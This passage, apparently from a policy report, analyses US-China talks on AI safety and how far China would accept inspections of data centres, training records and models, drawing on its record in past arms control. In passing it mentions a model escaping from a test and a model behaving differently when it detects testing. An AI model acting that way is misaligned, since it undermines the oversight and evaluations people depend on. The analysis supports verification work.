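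The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said its aim would be to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider agenda. Bessent's aim is easier to agree on, because each government could tighten control over its own companies without showing the other its laboratories.

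At a summit in Washington in September, Chinese and American leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. China has accepted similar arrangements for missile launches, but an AI incident is much easier to hide than a launch. If a Chinese or American model escaped from a test, the other country might learn of it only if the model's home government reported it.

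The September agreement called for a meeting of the AI dialogue by November. It is unclear whether officials held it on time. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November but disagreed. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi wanted cooperation on safety and AI that stays under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) reports that they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

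China now sounds keener on international AI rules than the United States does. The difference is real, but while the United States rejects global AI rules, China can easily support them in general terms, as it has done with biological weapons inspections.

A British proposal could lead China to be more specific. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain wants to pursue as G20 president in 2027. The compact would include independent checks. It is unclear whether China would accept such checks, and from whom. As of 5 December, the proposal had no detailed terms to accept or refuse.

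### The military AI declaration

At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Thirty-five of the 85 countries attending signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China had endorsed a similar text at the first such summit in 2023, but did not endorse the one at the second in 2024.

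The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control. Li promised that China would avoid an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency". As with China's nuclear forces, policy transparency means explaining its policy without letting anyone see its weapons.

China's official account of Li's remarks gives no reason for not signing, but Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, argued that the principles were vague and could lock in the Western lead, and that China needed freedom to develop its own systems while catching up. Wu sees a similar fear behind China's distrust of nuclear arms control.

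Jin also thought verification was a problem for both countries, because military AI involves secrets that neither will show and each would suspect the other of signing and then cheating. This is a journalist's analysis, not a government position. It also explains only part of China's decision not to sign, because the declaration was not binding and China could have signed it without accepting any inspections. Still, if Chinese officials share Jin's view, they would probably want military AI left out of any inspection agreement, as they have already left it out of the Shanghai organisation.

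### Conditions from Chinese experts

Chinese scholars have been more specific than their government. The newsletter on the May agreement collects several of their proposals, which are not official policy but do contribute to the debate in Beijing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks. In a parallel exercise, each country could test its own models and compare results with the other, and neither would need access to the other's models. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the promise about nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add more detailed controls. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the governments would have to agree which uses to forbid, and a partial ban would be much harder to check than a total one.

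Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out three conditions for cooperation, the first of which is reciprocity. She proposed that China and the US exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating models and experience of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). But she wrote that China would not accept reviews or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". The chemical weapons treaty would meet this condition, since both countries helped negotiate it and both receive inspectors, but an audit scheme that Washington wrote for American chips would not.

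Cai also insists on openness, meaning that developing countries must take part in AI governance and a few technological powers should not run it as a closed club. This would count against a deal in which only Americans and Chinese inspected each other. A multilateral arrangement fits China's experience better, because nearly all the inspectors China has admitted came from international organisations. But a large membership could slow the talks, and most members would have no advanced AI of their own to inspect.

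Cai's remaining condition could cause inspectors the most trouble. She would limit cooperation to serious dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. She warns against using security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. She may mainly have American export controls in mind. But developers train their most powerful models in civilian data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies. If China read the condition strictly, it could agree that loss of control was a shared danger and still keep inspectors out of the data centres they would need to check.

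## What the record predicts for each kind of AI inspection

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare very large AI training runs to each other in advance. The agreement would cover any run that used more than a set amount of computing, and a joint secretariat would monitor the declared runs. An undeclared run above that size would break the agreement, but neither country would have to stop developing AI.

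The table applies China's record to six checks that could support such an agreement. It assumes that the agreement is binding and that the United States accepts the same checks. If either condition were missing, China would probably agree to much less.

| Measure | Nearest precedents | Likely Chinese response | Confidence | What would prove this wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of large data centres | Chemical plant and plutonium declarations | Declares civil centres, leaves out military ones | High | China refuses while the United States declares its own, or omits large civil centres |
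| Remote monitoring | Test-ban stations | Agrees, then bargains for years over equipment and data | Moderate | Monitors are sending data from most declared centres within a year |
| Visits to sites China lists | IAEA voluntary offer agreement | Accepts, with a list it can change | High | China will not list any commercial data centre |
| Visits to sites inspectors choose | OPCW industry inspections; complementary access | Accepts for declared civil centres, with a yearly limit; refuses for other buildings | Moderate | China demands a veto over each choice, or opens undeclared buildings |
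| Audits of training records and models | IAEA accounts; patient records in Wuhan | Shows agreed records in China, refuses copies and raw data | Low | China withholds the agreed records, or lets inspectors rerun a part of the training that they choose |
| Short-notice visits to undeclared or military sites | Challenge inspections; test-ban inspections | Excludes military sites, wants a way to block other visits | Moderate | China opens a military data centre, or gives up any power to block a visit |

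### Declarations and remote monitoring

China already declares more than a thousand chemical plants under a binding treaty, so it would probably declare its civil data centres too. Other governments could spot the larger ones by satellite, so leaving one out would be risky. The main reason for doubt is that China stopped its voluntary plutonium declarations as its plutonium industry began to grow. Declaring data centres could become just as awkward, because Washington would learn how much computing power China had.

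Monitoring equipment would probably take longer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald, examines ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and for what. It covers only methods that could be in place in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed them for American export controls but think the methods could also help monitor international agreements. A long delay like the one at China's test-ban stations would therefore probably come from arguments over contracts and data, not from the technology.

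A monitor in a data centre also reveals more than a seismometer. Daley notes that even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. The other side could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. China could reasonably argue for limiting what each device records. It would probably be most suspicious of location trackers, because the United States could use them to enforce its export controls.

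### Choosing which data centres to visit

China would likely accept visits to sites on a list it draws up itself, because it has accepted the same arrangement for nuclear plants since the 1980s. These visits are among the least useful checks, because China could leave out any site where it planned a secret training run. Some Chinese cloud companies might welcome inspectors if a clean report helped them win foreign customers. China had a similar commercial motive with the HTR-PM reactor, which it hoped to export.

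Inspectors would learn more if they could choose among all the declared civil centres, as the OPCW does among China's chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the number of visits, and a similar limit would matter more for AI. Suppose China declared 200 data centres and inspectors could visit 20 a year. Each centre would have a one-in-ten chance of a visit each year, but only a one-in-forty chance during a three-month training run. If only ten centres were large enough for a run above the threshold, inspectors could visit each of those twice a year.

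China's Additional Protocol suggests that it would refuse visits to undeclared buildings. But China would find a refusal harder to justify under an AI agreement, because it would have promised not to hide large training runs, whereas it had never promised to give up nuclear weapons.

### Training records and models

No earlier regime has asked China for anything quite like an audit of a training run. The IAEA has written rights and sees the accounts of selected plants. The WHO's experts had no written rights and got mostly summaries. So China would probably let inspectors read logs at a developer's offices if an agreement listed those logs precisely, and refuse requests for anything else.

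Cryptography could reduce how much a developer has to show inspectors. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let a company run an agreed program on its private data, then prove that it used the right program and data. The inspector sees only the result. This would protect the company's secrets, but it would not prove that the company had disclosed every training run. Shih and colleagues treat proof-based methods as a complement to oversight and to checks built into infrastructure.

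Some Chinese experts favour this kind of check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, proposes tamper-evident records of which model was run and what it did. Dong also wants outside testers to examine models without seeing their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. But Dong warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so checks would have to continue after the model is released.

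Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so inspectors could test them without visiting the developer. Inspectors would still need records to find out how much computing power training used, and access to any stronger model the developer had not released.

### Short-notice and military visits

China has agreed to two treaties that could let inspectors into military sites, the chemical weapons treaty and the test ban, so it might accept a similar clause for AI. But it had ended its chemical weapons programme before it joined the first, and stopped nuclear testing before it signed the second. Military data centres are in use now and likely to become more important, so China would probably want to exclude them, as would the United States.

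For a suspected civil site, China would want a way to stop a visit. The test ban lets council members vote on each inspection, but a two-country agreement has no neutral members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how joint commissions handled disputes under the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The commissions decided by consensus, so if AI inspectors needed a similar commission's approval, either government could block a visit to its own territory. Officials from other countries could break the deadlock, and the *Yinhe* search suggests that China finds a neutral party easier to accept.

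China might also respond too slowly to inspection requests. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports doubts about the military hotline between the two countries, because Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials wait for top leaders to decide on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A data centre manager might also wait for approval before admitting inspectors. Even an innocent delay would look suspicious, because computer records are easy to delete. Data centres could reduce this problem by automatically sending sealed copies of their logs to a secure store before anyone asks for a visit.

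### How AI differs from the earlier cases

China may well make the same demands in AI talks that it made in earlier arms-control talks. According to AsiaOne, its foreign ministry has formally assigned AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. But AI differs from the weapons covered by earlier treaties in ways that could change the outcome of the talks.

No country has an exempt status in AI like that of the nuclear-weapon states. China's conduct under the chemical weapons treaty, which also has no exempt members, suggests that this makes inspections of civil data centres more likely, as long as the leading AI powers don't exempt themselves. The United States and China could do so in the coalition that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose, because they would lead it.

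**Shared hardware.** A single computing cluster can serve banks, scientists and an army, which Daley compares with the mixed uses of biotechnology. Sharing makes China less likely to accept visits and audits, because an inspector checking a commercial training run might learn about military work. It would also make a military exemption easy to abuse, because if one army contract put a whole data centre off limits, either government could close almost any site to inspectors. The agreement would need to define its limits by the size of the training run, regardless of who paid for it.

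McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimated before the May 2026 summit that China was eight months behind in AI, and expected it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American firms. The gap between the two countries' publicly available models has probably narrowed since then. Being behind makes an agreement on warnings more attractive to China, because it would learn what the leading country was preparing, but it makes an agreement on limits less attractive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

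Commercial secrets make both countries less willing to accept audits, and the United States probably has more to lose. Its leading companies keep their model weights secret, while many Chinese developers publish theirs. Chinese companies would still want to protect their training data and methods. Similar concerns were part of why the United States rejected biological weapons inspections.

AI could change too quickly for treaty talks and fixed limits to keep up. The test ban talks lasted about 31 months. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. That is a loose measure, but at that rate, talks of the same length would span nearly eight doublings. A fixed limit on training computation would also become outdated. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after four years a run just under the limit could achieve what once took 16 times as much computation.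 Daley writes that developers can also improve some models without a new training run, by giving them more computation while they answer questions.

Rapid change in AI favours a simple agreement with technical rules that officials can revise quickly, but China's preference for consensus would make revision harder. Preparing verification methods before formal talks begin could save time. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and Daley suggests much shorter joint trials for AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals.

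### Would China refuse, or sign and cheat?

McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council, doubts that China would accept meaningful limits on AI or comply with them. He argues that China would see such limits as arms control, which it distrusts. When the two governments discussed AI in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

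McGuire also argues that China has never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but neither agreement provided for inspectors. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, so the test ban left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. China later accepted chemical inspections without a comparable crisis.

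McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms-control commitments "poor" but does not name a breach. The IAEA and the OPCW have not publicly reported a Chinese violation, though they see only part of what China does. American charges that China conducted a secret nuclear test and illegal research on toxins remain unresolved. China broke a political promise, not a treaty, when it ended its plutonium declarations. McGuire is right that China distrusts arms control and has long refused to limit its weapons in a deal with Washington, but the public evidence does not show that it usually breaks the agreements it joins.

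Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, have almost the opposite worry. They think China wants AI arms control because American courts would hold the United States to an agreement while the Communist Party let China cheat, and because the agreement would slow the United States down while China caught up.

The record supports McGuire more than it supports Dodge and Hochberg on whether China wants limits. China has usually tried to refuse or narrow inspections before agreeing to them. A government that planned to ignore the rules would have less reason to fight over their wording, although weak rules would also help it cheat. In its AI proposals so far, China has asked for cooperation rather than limits that inspectors would check.

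Dodge and Hochberg draw their view of Chinese cheating from trade agreements. Their arms-control examples are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. They do not discuss the hundreds of chemical inspections in China, which are a closer test. American law is also less reliable than they suggest, because it lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that the chemical weapons treaty requires.

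More optimistic analysts point to China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work with Chinese regulators. This shows that China can host inspectors in a sensitive industry, though it has done so at only two plants. Compliance could also fail locally, even if Beijing meant to keep the agreement. Between 2013 and 2017, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting pollution and disabling air monitors. Local officials might protect a prized AI company in the same way. Inspection teams from the central government eventually curbed the pollution fraud, so Beijing can enforce its rules when it wants to.

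### Is an AI agreement impossible to verify?

McGuire thinks so, and so do Dodge and Hochberg, who point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could count. That is a serious objection to controlling how people use AI, but it matters less for an agreement about large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort.

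Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep advanced chips from China, including chips already in circulation. That would require some of the same chip tracking that a treaty would. They cite smuggling to show how poorly export controls work today. A treaty would need better tracking than export controls do, because one large hidden cluster could defeat it, while export controls can slow China down even if some chips get through.

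Whether verification is good enough also depends on how much cheating a government will risk. Daley, drawing on Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that this is a political choice. In 1963 no seismologist could have calculated whether three inspections were enough or seven were necessary. Neither McGuire nor Dodge and Hochberg say how small a secret training run inspectors would have to detect. A hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would matter greatly under a strict ban, but much less under an agreement to give warning of the largest runs.

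Better technology may not settle the argument. Daley describes a cycle in which a country that fears spying shares less data. The missing data leave doubts, so critics demand more access, which increases the fear. Daley proposes that both sides test in advance what each device can detect and what secrets it leaks. Critics would then have to base new demands on evidence, though the two governments would still have to trust whoever ran the tests.

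### Pressure or benefits

McGuire proposes tighter export controls to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects China would then accept limits to restrain the United States, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior AI to catch any cheating. This seems to conflict with his claim that nobody could verify an agreement.

The record gives little support for using pressure this way. American pressure did little to open Chinese sites to inspectors, and trade benefits seem to have done more. Goldstein and Salib also want to use economic pressure, but to reach a mutual deal. The long lead McGuire wants could convince China that it was being asked to accept second place.

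Wasil, Barnett and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe uses of the technology, as the IAEA and the OPCW do in their fields. Dodge and Hochberg reply that such sharing has sometimes helped countries build nuclear weapons. The benefit China most wants is advanced chips, and McGuire opposes supplying them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also rejects trading chips for safety promises. The United States would therefore have to offer something else, perhaps reliable information about its own training runs.

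Singer agrees that the 2024 talks failed but thinks China has since become more serious about the dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American company Anthropic said the laboratory's results resembled Anthropic's. Singer wants the two countries to compare testing methods without sharing the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous.

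McGuire also predicted that the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would be hard to extend to other military uses of AI. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement counts only slightly against McGuire's prediction, because human involvement can mean very little and neither country can check whether the other keeps its word.

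### If the United States refuses

Washington might reject some of these checks before Beijing does. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in early October, soon after the Washington summit made progress on the subject and weeks before he rejected global AI rules in Shenzhen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also notes that Beijing announced the dialogue agreed in May as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

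The United States would probably find declarations and visits to listed sites the easiest to accept. Companies would strongly resist audits of developers and visits to sites that inspectors choose, and both would raise constitutional questions about searches. Chinese inspectors would be especially unwelcome, because McGuire and others accuse China of stealing American AI technology. Using inspectors from other countries might ease that concern, but companies would still worry about leaks.

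If the United States refused a check, China would almost certainly refuse it too. China has not accepted any highly intrusive inspection that the United States had rejected. Its refusal would be weak evidence of how it would respond if the United States accepted the same check.

Whether Washington has good reason to refuse depends partly on how much a lead in AI is worth. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could make an agreement work without trust. Daley is more cautious. The country in front would have little reason to reveal its plans if a short lead could bring a lasting advantage, but both countries benefit from knowing what is coming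 if rivals always catch up.

The current dialogue will provide some early evidence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to share testing methods and alerts about serious incidents. China would weaken McGuire's case if it sent technical experts this time and reported an embarrassing incident before anyone else found it. Even the prediction that China would accept remote monitoring would look too optimistic if it sent only diplomats and left American calls unanswered.
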